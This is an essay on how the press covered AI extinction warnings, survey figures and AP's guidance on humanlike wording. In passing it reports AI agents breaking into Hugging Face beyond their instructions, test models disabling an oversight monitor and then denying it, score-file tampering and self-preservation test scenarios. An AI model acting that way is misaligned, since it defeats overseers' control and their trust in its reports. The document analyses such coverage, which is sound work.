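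*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) turned a minimum into an estimate. Hubinger's post put the chance at "more than 10%", which could mean 11% or 60%. The article's first sentence also added that the danger applied "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from the post it quoted. This makes the forecast sound more comforting, since readers may assume that the safeguards are coming, whereas Hubinger had just written that his employer had no plan.

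Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) reported that "some experts privately fear a double-digit risk", although the figure came from one named man who had posted it publicly. The headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* went further by describing companies as "knowing" that AI could kill all humans within a decade, but the article's opening lines correctly attributed the estimate to Hubinger.

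Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described Coxon's argument more carefully than most. She pointed out that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but not fake. But she then wrote that Anthropic "is not on a path" to a solution, whereas Hubinger's phrase, "not clearly on track," leaves open that it might be.

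Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* quoted only the second half of Coxon's statement in its headline, presenting "AI could kill us all by end of decade" as his own prediction. He clearly shares the fear, so this doesn't misrepresent him badly, but it omits the new information, his testimony about what the builders believe. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* included that testimony with the words "Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030".

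Readers also need an explanation of probabilities like Hubinger's, which almost no story had room for. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can collect a few hundred such forecasts and check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that won't show that Hubinger was wrong, because he didn't say extinction was certain. He can express how worried he is more precisely with a number than with an adjective, but the number may still be badly off.

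### The interviews and Amodei's reply

Over the following days, Coxon told Anderson Cooper of CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and WIRED that his former colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". These statements are consistent, because he thinks that existing models can't kill everyone but that models capable of improving themselves may arrive very soon. International Business Times printed all three, but anyone who saw only the CNN clip or only the WIRED quotation would have missed half of his position.

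Coxon also told the BBC that some people in the industry were thinking of buying land because they feared that rapid progress would make society unstable. The Polish tabloid Super Biznes covered this in *Twórcy sztucznej inteligencji boją się własnego dzieła*, whose headline said AI's creators were buying plots "in case of the end of the world". This overstated both what people were doing and what they feared. But the article also told readers that Coxon's warning was his assessment of the future and not proof that it would happen. Many articles in more respectable publications left that out.

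In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI advances shared by companies in democratic countries, and eventually cooperation with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. When Cooper then asked Amodei about his former employee, he replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*.

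He added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry. Coxon may have said something like that in one of his interviews, but the first post of his thread accused two companies, by name, of acting irresponsibly. Mint quoted that accusation a few lines earlier but didn't point out the difference.

A natural headline such as "Anthropic's boss agrees with researcher who quit" hides a dispute. Coxon had suggested that the companies might need a temporary ban on improving their models' abilities. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he told Cooper that moving too slowly would also be dangerous, because the wrong people would end up in charge of the technology. paddo concluded that the two men agree about the problem but disagree about the remedy. Readers need to know about that disagreement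 to decide what governments should do.

In the headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) faulted Coxon for not saying what "we" are supposed to do about it. Coxon had little to offer ordinary readers, but for the companies he had proposed coordination and possibly the ban, which are more concrete than anything in the 2023 statement.

### What did the figures rest on?

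Prospect, a British magazine, published the sharpest criticism of the coverage. It found "remarkably" little questioning of where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and blamed this on an assumption that people who make the technology must know best. Its example was the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, said that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable" and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

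An interviewer could have asked Hinton why his figure was 10% and not 1% or 50%, or what result in the next year would make him lower it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report that noted Hubinger had not explained how AI would wipe people out. Few other outlets mentioned this.

The reply to Prospect is that insiders' beliefs are news whether or not they can justify them. Stanciuc argued that Hubinger was describing the state of work he was responsible for, so his post was neither a leak nor a quotation out of context. If an aircraft maker's head of safety publicly gave its new plane a one in ten chance of crashing, newspapers would rightly report it before anyone had seen his calculations. They would also ask for the calculations, and passengers would want to know if there were none.

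Both points hold, because the posts contain different kinds of claims. Hubinger is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and he and Marks can describe what their colleagues think. They have only a judgement about the probability of extinction, formed by people who work together and have probably read the same arguments. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison is fair for a pretraining researcher but not for Hubinger, who works on the problem in question. Prospect called both men "mere foot soldiers", which understates the seniority of someone who leads Anthropic's alignment research.

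Prospect explained the alarm largely in cultural terms. It traced the fear back through *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play about rebellious robots, and it argued that AI companies benefit from seeming to possess a terrible power. Even if all of this is true, extinction may still be possible. The magazine complained that reporters had skipped the evidence for the warning, but a reader could object that its history of robot stories skips that evidence too.

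A few outlets asked how extinction might happen. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo* included several named experts. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham described an attack on the control systems of a transport network or a nuclear power station, which would be catastrophic but well short of extinction. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey doubted the premise, saying that a really clever AI would realise it depended on people for materials, energy and cooling. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, expected billions of uncontrollable agents to compete for resources, with humans as collateral damage. These answers don't settle the question, but readers can compare them. Rogoyski's objection, for instance, fails if machines can one day run the mines and power stations themselves.

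### What changed at NPR

In NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough*, Brett Neely, an editor who oversees AI coverage at the American public broadcaster, said that Coxon's resignation had changed the pace and that listeners and the network's own programmes wanted more AI stories. He did not think it had changed how NPR covers the subject. NPR mainly added explanation. In the week after the story broke, he edited a basic conversation about why anyone fears for humanity, which tried to separate hyperbole from grounds for concern.

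A later NPR story followed up on one of Amodei's proposals, the use of outside evaluators. Researchers told the reporter, Huo Jingnan, that they don't get enough time with the models and that test results poorly predict how a model will behave. This is a good use of an extinction story because it checks whether anyone can keep a promise made during the excitement. Neely also wants his team to keep reporting on current harms. The host disclosed that NPR had just accepted a grant from the Tarbell Center for its AI coverage.

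Neely's one regret was about the Hugging Face break-in in July. He said his team hadn't understood its gravity and had taken several days to respond properly, partly because the information arrived "in dribs and drabs". This real intrusion by hundreds of AI agents was slow to become a big story because it was technical and the facts came out piecemeal, whereas September's seven posts about a possible future were clearly written and easy to report the same morning.

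### When a share of researchers becomes a chance of extinction

In January 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published the largest poll of AI researchers up to that time, with 2,778 respondents. Many news outlets reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explained that half of the respondents had given a probability of 5% or more. The 5% is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it doesn't mean that researchers agree on 5%.

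The other widely quoted result is easier to misreport because it contains two percentages. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A reporter might turn this into "a 38% chance of extinction" or "researchers put the chance at 10%". Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers say 10% and the other 60 say 1%. Then 40% of them give at least a 10% chance, but none of them gives a 40% chance, the average answer is 4.6%, and the median is 1%.

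The questions were about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which could mean that people survive but have no control over their future. A headline about AI wiping out humanity describes only extinction.

Small differences in wording also changed the answers. The median was 5% when AI Impacts asked about future AI advances causing such an outcome, and 10% when it asked a different group about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause makes an event easier to picture, and people tend to rate events they can picture as more probable, so the respondents probably weren't being careless. The result suggests that reporters shouldn't draw conclusions from the difference between 5% and 10%.

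Scientific American collected researchers' objections to a survey that asked about human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would occur. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done any careful analysis before answering.

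Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She said the subject deserves at least one survey, and didn't claim that it should replace other research. Her answer is persuasive on that point, since a poll is a sound way to learn what researchers think, but a newspaper is wrong to report the result as a measurement of the danger. When critics noted that AI Impacts receives money from effective altruists, she replied that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting extinction.

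The survey invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% replied. If people who worry about AI were keener to answer, the results would overstate the field's concern. The survey lost at least one sceptic, Dietterich, this way. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, guessed that busy senior people were less likely to respond than junior ones, and it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the results. In the most extreme case, which nobody believes, all of the 17,000 or so who didn't reply would have answered zero, and only about 7% of those invited would have given 5% or more. But a reporter who writes "half of AI researchers" rather than "half of those who replied" is assuming that the other 86% think the same way.

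Scientific American made a similar mistake in the other direction when its headline stated as fact that the survey exaggerates the risk. Showing that would require knowing how large the risk is. The subheading was more careful, suggesting that the survey "may have been biased", and the article reported critics who thought so.

### A median year with a condition attached

Forecasts of when an advanced kind of AI will arrive can also mislead when they assume that it will arrive. In an invented example, experts in a survey give a median probability of 80% that artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2100. They are then told to assume that it will, and to name the year by which they would give it even odds of having arrived. Their median answer is 2050.

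"Experts expect human-level AI by 2050" would be the obvious headline. It leaves out the condition attached to the year. The experts gave even odds of arrival by 2050 only if this kind of AI arrives before 2100 at all. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40%, which means that the panel considers arrival by 2050 somewhat less likely than not. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance would have to reach 62.5%, and that happens in some later year.

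Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate figure. Suppose three experts give 90%, 80% and 50% for arrival before 2100, and 50%, 90% and 20% for arrival by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of arrival by 2050 are 45%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 45%. A reporter who wants the exact figure has to ask the survey's organisers for the individual answers. "About 40%" is close enough for a newspaper if the story explains how it was calculated.

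None of these numbers is a probability of extinction. A system that matches people at a wide range of tasks may not be a superintelligence, and a superintelligence might not kill anyone. When a story puts "AGI by 2050" beside "10% chance of extinction", readers may combine the two forecasts, even though different people made them about different things.

### One believer and one sceptic

Journalists often deal with disagreement by quoting one person from each side. This can make experts seem more evenly divided than they are, a problem researchers call false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), a study of climate reporting, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half of the stories they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were causing global warming and that natural changes could explain it. Climate scientists were much less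 evenly divided than this coverage suggested.

Experts disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI, and whether quoting one believer and one sceptic represents them fairly depends on the claim in dispute. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey split about evenly on whether the chance is at least 5%, so one voice on each side of that claim is a reasonable summary. Equal time greatly overstates support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. It also overstates support for the claim that the danger is too far-fetched to discuss. In all three cases, quoting only a believer and a sceptic leaves out the large group who think extinction is unlikely but worth some effort to prevent.

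The choice of experts matters as well. Mitchell noted that AI Impacts had not drawn respondents from the main conferences on AI and ethics. Bender, quoted in Prospect, objected to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She said people in the industry get a respectful hearing whether they are enthusiastic or frightened, while critics are ignored or put in the "sceptics box". In a written story, that box might be a paragraph near the end with a sentence or two from a dissenter.

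The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*, a short retelling of the BBC's report on Hubinger, has a section headed "Experts Question the Warnings" that cites only one expert, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations. She told the BBC that she was shocked by the warnings and suggested that marketing might explain some of them, since AI companies are preparing to sell shares. The article doesn't report any argument from her that extinction is unlikely. A reader would reasonably conclude that sceptics suspect people's motives but have no reasons for their doubt, although Rogoyski had one, and so do the researchers who think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities.

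Accusing people who warn about AI of marketing leaves them only their honesty to defend. Coxon could point to the shares he had given up, which shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Tenbarge's newsletter, subtitled "Behind the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", follows this pattern throughout and explains the views of people who fear AI by their interests.

Some of the people quoted as disagreeing are answering different questions. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" would neglect the companies' power today. Hubinger was estimating what might happen by 2036. Stilgoe's point about regulation would still need an answer if Hubinger's estimate were correct, and the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the companies. A reporter who presents them as two sides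 of a debate is contrasting only their tone. It would be better to show Stilgoe Hubinger's claim, ask which part he thinks is wrong, and print his reason.

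## Should a news story say that an AI system thinks, wants or goes rogue?

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes the AP Stylebook, a writing guide that many newsrooms follow. Since 2023 its editors have advised reporters not to write about AI systems as if they were people. When AP repeated the advice in September 2026, staff at three leading AI companies objected.

### What AP tells reporters

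Before it had a chapter on AI, the Associated Press (AP) warned in an entry on ChatGPT against attributing human characteristics to ChatGPT and similar tools. PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for ChatGPT, “Woke” and More* covered the entry in June 2023, and AP highlighted the warning in its own list of changes.

AP followed with the full chapter, including ten key terms, in August 2023. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* announced it. AP asks reporters to explain how a system works, where people use it, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. It warns them about far-fetched claims from developers and tells them not to quote a company on the power of its own technology without checking. It also warns against focusing entirely on the distant future, so an outlet can still run stories about superintelligence if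 it covers present concerns too.

Garance Burke, the AP investigative reporter who led the work, told the Reuters Institute (2023) that reporters covering AI were often too fascinated with robots. They wrote as if AI models had feelings or humanlike agency, and she wanted them to write about the people who develop and supervise the models.

AP Stylebook's *AI*, a guide that collects the main entries on the subject, explains that AI systems "do not have thoughts or feelings", although their responses can make it seem that they do. It tells reporters not to call a system "he" or "she", and to remember that the system's makers have their own biases and aims. But AP allows "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, if reporters explain that the technology produces falsehoods.

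*AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reported that the 58th edition of the Stylebook, published in May 2026, has a new entry for "AI agent". AP describes agents as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and asks reporters to explain what the particular agent is for. So AP lets reporters write that software acts without a person directing each step, which Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist treated as an error in 2022.

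AP posted a reminder on X on 23 September: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, Futurism). It again told reporters to avoid language that gives the systems human characteristics. Its older entries had already said that the systems are not conscious and have no thoughts or feelings. "Want" and "understand" are harder to rule out, because people often use both words about behaviour. A chess player may say that a program wants to trade queens without supposing that it feels desire.

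### The case for the rule

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and her research partner Nanna Inie make the most detailed case against describing AI systems in humanlike terms. They argue that such language oversells systems that are likely to disappoint and draws attention away from the people responsible for them. For example, "ChatGPT helps the students" presents the product as acting, when students are using a tool that a company built.

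They borrow part of the argument from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" were assuming what they still had to prove. McDermott suggested calling it something like "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it did some part of understanding. A reporter who repeats a company's phrase "reasoning model" accepts a similar claim without asking for proof.

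Bender and Inie object to "lied" in particular because it implies that a system can understand communication, wants to take part in it and has chosen how to do so. They blame design as well as journalism, since companies build chatbots that write "I" and reply in a chat window.

*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation Brookings, applies the argument to law. If a statute refers to AI making a decision, it may be unclear whether the decision is the software's output or an official's choice to act on it. Brookings recommends verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software, and "decide" only for people and institutions. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match.

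Reserving every verb of choice for people works well when a person decides what to do with a system's output, as when a bank's software scores a loan application and the bank refuses the loan. It works less well when an agent acts on its output directly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no employee read a list of ranked options and picked a target, so a reporter following this rule would have trouble explaining how the agents came to attack that company.

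Anika Collier Navaroli, who writes an advice column on technology for journalists, blames reporters for borrowing the companies' own language. In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in October 2026, she repeats her earlier argument that companies use humanlike descriptions to escape accountability for flaws that people designed into the systems. EPIC, an American privacy group, offers less deliberate explanations in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*: frightening headlines attract views, and some writers may not know that the headlines are wrong. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November column in Editor and Publisher, that giving machines intentions and emotions can exaggerate the threat they pose.

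### Replacement words

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, list substitutes:

| Common wording | Their substitute |
|---|---|
| model mistakes | model errors |
| answer | output |
| goal | success condition |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| chatbots are good at | chatbots are good for |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

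Some of these would improve a news story. "Success condition" is more precise than "goal" for what a test rewards. It would have suited OpenAI's boat race, where the game's points did not match the designers' goal.

The last substitute would fail in a newspaper because readers would need a paragraph of explanation, and Bender and Inie say they want terms that need none. They seem to know this, since they invite better ideas and mention the unpleasant sound of its initials as an advantage.

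The phrase "good for" is a more serious problem in stories about AI safety. Bender and Inie prefer to describe what people use a system for instead of what it is capable of, but evaluators often test for abilities that no customer asked for. Changing "good at" to "good for" in "The model is good at finding ways into other people's computers" turns a test result into a recommendation.

### Three replies from AI companies

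Alan Rozenshtein, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, wrote that he wasn't sure a style book "should be making such confident metaphysical pronouncements", as Landymore reported. His criticism of the wording of AP's post is fair. AP stated as fact that the systems do not think or want. It could instead have told reporters not to write that they do, because nobody has established that they do. The practical advice would be the same, since a newspaper needs evidence before it prints that a machine feels something. A reporter who writes that a model certainly feels nothing also takes a side, though probably the more widely held one.

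Henry Shevlin, the Google DeepMind philosopher who had warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism", replied that people use mental words all the time "without literal commitment". He pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. The example is weak because readers of the review know that the robot is fictional, while some people who use chatbots believe the chatbot has a mind. A better example is a driver who says the satnav thinks the car is in a field, because the satnav is real and nobody takes the driver literally.

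Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further and wrote that "AIs *clearly* think and understand." He called any definition of thinking flawed if it excludes systems that can solve a Millennium Problem on their own. The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI says its models have solved one, but Landymore notes that the claim is controversial.

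Even if the proof is sound, Ball's argument depends on what "think" means. If thinking is whatever solves hard problems, a system that solves them thinks by definition, and the word adds nothing to what readers already know from the proof. If thinking also requires experience, the proof doesn't settle whether the system thinks. His argument also covers only two of AP's four verbs, because a system could solve every problem on the list without wanting or feeling anything.

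All three men work for companies that sell AI, and AP's guidance asks reporters to consider the motives of people who make claims about advanced AI. Such a connection can easily be left out. For example, Wisdom of Crowds' *Is ‘Super-Intelligence’ Intelligent?*, the notice for a public discussion prompted by AP's post, listed Shevlin under Cambridge without mentioning Google DeepMind.

Some advocates of plainer language have commercial interests too. The Los Angeles Times column *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026), which supports plainer language, relies heavily on Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. Suleyman accuses Anthropic of promoting the idea that its models may be conscious. The column discloses that Microsoft is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest customers, and that Suleyman wants to stop paying Anthropic.

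### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out a fuller version of Shevlin's point decades earlier. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what something will do. Someone predicting a chess computer's next move could work out every electrical change in its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance. They could learn how the program works and assume that it will run as designed, which he called the design stance. Or they could take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a player that knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win, and asking what a sensible player would do in that position.

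The physical stance is far too slow, and the design stance requires knowledge of the program that an opponent rarely has. The intentional stance avoids both problems, and it works well enough for a player to predict that the computer will take an undefended queen.

Dennett also gave an example in *Brainstorms* (1978) that answers a common objection. He recalled a programmer complaining that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the code amounted to such an instruction. The tendency came from many parts working together, but the remark was still a useful description of how the program played.

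The same reasoning helps testers, even if they haven't decided whether a model feels desire. If they suppose that it wants a high score, they can predict that it might edit the file where the test software records the score, and check whether it can.

Dennett went beyond Shevlin's modest claim. He held that if we can reliably predict what something does, across many situations, by taking the intentional stance, then it really does have beliefs and desires, because having them amounts to nothing more than that. Many philosophers disagree, but a reporter can find the method useful without accepting his view. Dennett still wanted limits, and in 2023 he called for a ban on "counterfeit people", his name for AI systems that pass themselves off as human.

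Saying that a model "wants" something can also mislead. Someone who wants to keep a secret usually still wants to when the question is reworded, so readers who take "wants" literally won't expect that a model may refuse one version of a question and answer another.

Even people who argue for plain language sometimes use mental words for AI. Burke, in the same interview with the Reuters Institute, asked what training on conspiracy theories means for what "the model knows". Suleyman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worries about controlling something "that believes it may be conscious". The AP Stylebook's entry on ChatGPT mentions that it is difficult to find out how the chatbot "reaches conclusions". All three needed a short way to describe what a chatbot does, which is what Shevlin said people use such words for, and none was claiming that it has an inner life.

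### How often news writers use mental verbs

Researchers at Iowa State University, Brigham Young University and the University of Northern Colorado measured the habit that AP warns against. They searched News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries, for places where writers paired "AI" or "ChatGPT" with a mental verb such as "learns", "means" or "knows". Their study came out in November 2025, and SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026) carries Iowa State's account of it.

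They found fewer than they had expected. The most common verb was "needs" with "AI" (661 times) and "knows" with "ChatGPT" (32 times).

Many of the pairings weren't humanlike either. "AI needs large amounts of data" uses "needs" in the same way as "the car needs gas". In other sentences, such as "AI needs to be trained", the verb describes something people ought to do. "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing a person. The researchers concluded that writers can humanise AI to different degrees, so counting verbs can't show how much they do it.

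The 661 results amount to about one in every 30 million of the 20 billion words, but a better comparison would be with the number of sentences that mention AI, since most news has nothing to do with it. The search terms "AI" and "ChatGPT" miss phrases like "the model wants", "the agent decided" and "Claude thinks", which reporters often use in stories about AI safety. A search for verbs like "knows" could also miss "lied", "schemed" and "blackmailed", which describe deeds more than thoughts. The study came out before the incidents of 2026.

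Jo Mackiewicz, one of the researchers, said that humanlike language is much rarer in news writing than in everyday speech, though she added that no single definitive comparison exists. The team suggested that AP's guidance may have reduced its use in news. To test that, they would have to compare outlets that follow AP's guidance with outlets that don't, or the same outlets before and after 2023.

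### One sentence in three wordings

A reporter could write "The AI lied to its testers" about the experiment in which models told to succeed "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The reporter could describe those statements in mental, behavioural or mechanical terms.

| Wording | Sentence | Adds | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental | The AI wanted to hide what it had done, so it lied to its testers. | A motive, and a hint of what it might do next | The line between what happened and what someone inferred |
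| Behavioural | The AI switched off a monitor and then told its testers that it had not. | Two events that a reader could check against the test records | The reason for the false statement |
| Mechanical | When testers entered a question about the monitor, the model output text that contradicted the log. | A reminder that this is software producing text | Any sign that this was more than an ordinary wrong answer |

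The original sentence is closest to the mental version. Lying normally means saying something you believe is false in order to mislead somebody. So "lied", a short verb that fits easily into a headline, means that the system made a false statement, believed it was false and intended to mislead.

Mechanical wording, such as "the model output text that contradicts a record", is the least likely to draw an accusation of hype, but it can hide the finding. The same words describe a chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle. Bender and Inie would accept describing both cases the same way, since they hold that all of a language model's output is synthetic text and that only the people reading it can tell desirable output from undesirable. A safety researcher, though, runs the test because a false denial is different from a wrong date.

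To help separate the two, testers can check whether the model gives the correct answer when it gains nothing from a false one. They can also read its written reasoning for a plan to conceal what it did, although that reasoning may not reflect what drives the behaviour. If they find such a plan, a reporter can describe it: "Its written reasoning included a plan to hide the change from testers." Readers then learn much of what they would have learned from "lied", and they can see the evidence for the claim.

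The behavioural wording is usually best for a news story. Strict followers of Bender and Inie would still object to "told", but most readers will take it to mean that the words appeared on a screen. The sentence in the table still needs to state the test conditions. "AI model switched off monitor in simulation, then denied it" would work as a headline, and the first paragraph could mention the instruction to succeed "at all costs".

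Sometimes a reporter can't avoid a mental term such as "scheming" because researchers have given it a technical meaning. They use it to mean appearing to cooperate with developers while covertly pursuing a different aim. AP's approach to "hallucination" would work here too. The reporter can use the word once, explain it and then describe what the system did.

### Instruction, mind and blame

The argument over AP's post mixes three questions: whether the system did something nobody had told it to do, whether it has mental states, and who is accountable for what happened. Answering one doesn't settle the others, as some cases without computers show.

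| Event | Did anyone order it? | Is there a mind behind it? | Who may have to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog bites a postman | No | Yes, a dog's | The owner |
| A quarry's waste heap slides onto a road | No | No | The quarry company |
| A soldier obeys an unlawful order | Yes | Yes | The soldier and the officer |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | Disputed | OpenAI |

Reporters can often use records to establish whether an AI system broke its instructions. They need to know what the system was told to do, what its instructions ruled out and what it then did. The agents in the Hugging Face case fairly clearly broke their instructions, which ruled out the methods they used.

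Saying that an AI system "went rogue" mainly suggests that it broke away from what its operators had asked for, and that isn't always true. When researchers tell a model to succeed "at all costs" and it disables a monitor in its way, it has arguably done what they asked. The word "rogue" doesn't have to imply a mind, since a rogue wave has none.

"Rogue" can also suggest who is to blame. Calling someone a "rogue trader" implies that he betrayed the bank, and makes the bank sound like a victim even if its managers ignored warnings. This is the best reason to avoid "rogue" in a headline, and it would still hold if everyone agreed that AI systems have minds.

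In Columbia Journalism Review, Navaroli objects to the word with a story about a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help. The child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Nobody, she writes, would say that the child had escaped containment. Her comparison makes the incident sound less dramatic, but it doesn't show that the word is inaccurate, because a hotel lets its guests use the Wi-Fi, whereas Hugging Face had not let anyone take its private code and data. She also explains the child's success partly by "a ton of motivation", the kind of explanation that AP doesn't want for a machine.

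The question about mental states is the hardest, and most news stories don't need to answer it. A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence that it has them. Suleyman makes this point about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic encourages Claude to approach its own existence with curiosity, and the company trains Claude on the text. If Claude then writes about its existence with curiosity, the training may fully explain it. A reporter who quotes such a passage should tell readers about the training.

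Critics who say humanlike language helps companies avoid accountability sometimes weaken their own case. The investor Roger McNamee, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, wrote that companies use "rogue" and "scheme" to evade responsibility, that software does exactly what its programming dictates and that the hacking models "were programmed to hack and to lie about it". OpenAI did give its agents hacking tasks, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anil Seth made a similar claim that was wrong for the same reason. McNamee also objects to "scheme" but then uses "lie", another humanlike word, for what the models did.

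His conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. A company can be at fault because it built a dangerous system, tested it carelessly or failed to act on a warning, even if the system did something nobody had told it to do. Prosecutors and courts decide whether any of this was a crime, and a reporter's choice of verb shouldn't imply an answer.

Mechanical language can hide the people responsible as easily as mental verbs can. "The model output commands that reached an external server" avoids mental verbs, but it also doesn't name the company. Readers would learn more about who was responsible from "OpenAI's agents wanted to fool the scorer, and OpenAI had not closed off their route to the internet", even though AP would cut "wanted".

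## Is the coverage alarmist, and what does it do to readers?

Some critics say the press has frightened people about AI without good reason, and others say it has dismissed a serious danger. People use "alarmist" for stories that go beyond their evidence, but also for any story that scares them or suits a company they distrust. The critics are often arguing about different things: how big the danger is, why people warn of it, and whether the warnings draw attention away from other harms.

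### The case that this is another technology scare

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wants reporters to explain who funds warnings about AI, also thinks the coverage follows an old pattern. She wrote a book about the public's turn against social media companies, and in Freethink she calls the panic over AI "so much more extreme". She thinks the press presents two futures, in which AI either saves everyone or kills everyone, and pays too little attention to anything in between.

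Her best evidence is about what publishers gain from fear. In 2023, Steve Rose of The Guardian wrote that his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on its best-case scenarios. A Financial Times essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the newspaper's website the day it came out. A few popular articles aren't enough to show that fear attracted readers, since these may also have had better headlines. But editors can see the readership figures, and they have a commercial reason to commission more articles like them.

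*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* objects in particular to fear appeals, which try to persuade people by frightening them, and threat inflation, which makes a danger look bigger than it is. It accepts that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue calmly. On this account, "technopanic" describes a way of arguing, so a reporter can avoid both tactics and still conclude that a danger is serious.

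The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) claims that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American foreign-policy institute CSIS, traces the fear of AI partly to nuclear-age films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, and partly to people's loss of faith that democratic societies can manage themselves.

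This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it leaves out the warnings that were right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Nuclear weapons are also an awkward example, because the weapons existed even though the films were fiction. A reporter can't tell from the history of scares whether AI resembles electric lighting or asbestos.

Checking a story claim by claim is more useful. In September 2026, flyingpenguin's *LA Times Reports AI as Today's Satanic Panic* did this with a newspaper column that quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell said that AI models persuade people to commit suicide and are now "doing felonies by themselves". The critic pointed out that the column gave no cases, court records or criminal charges, and that the evidence of models trying to preserve themselves came from scenarios that testers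 had written. The last point is a fair complaint about the kind of evidence behind the claim. The complaint about charges is weaker, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not a prosecutor has charged anyone.

### Doom as advertising

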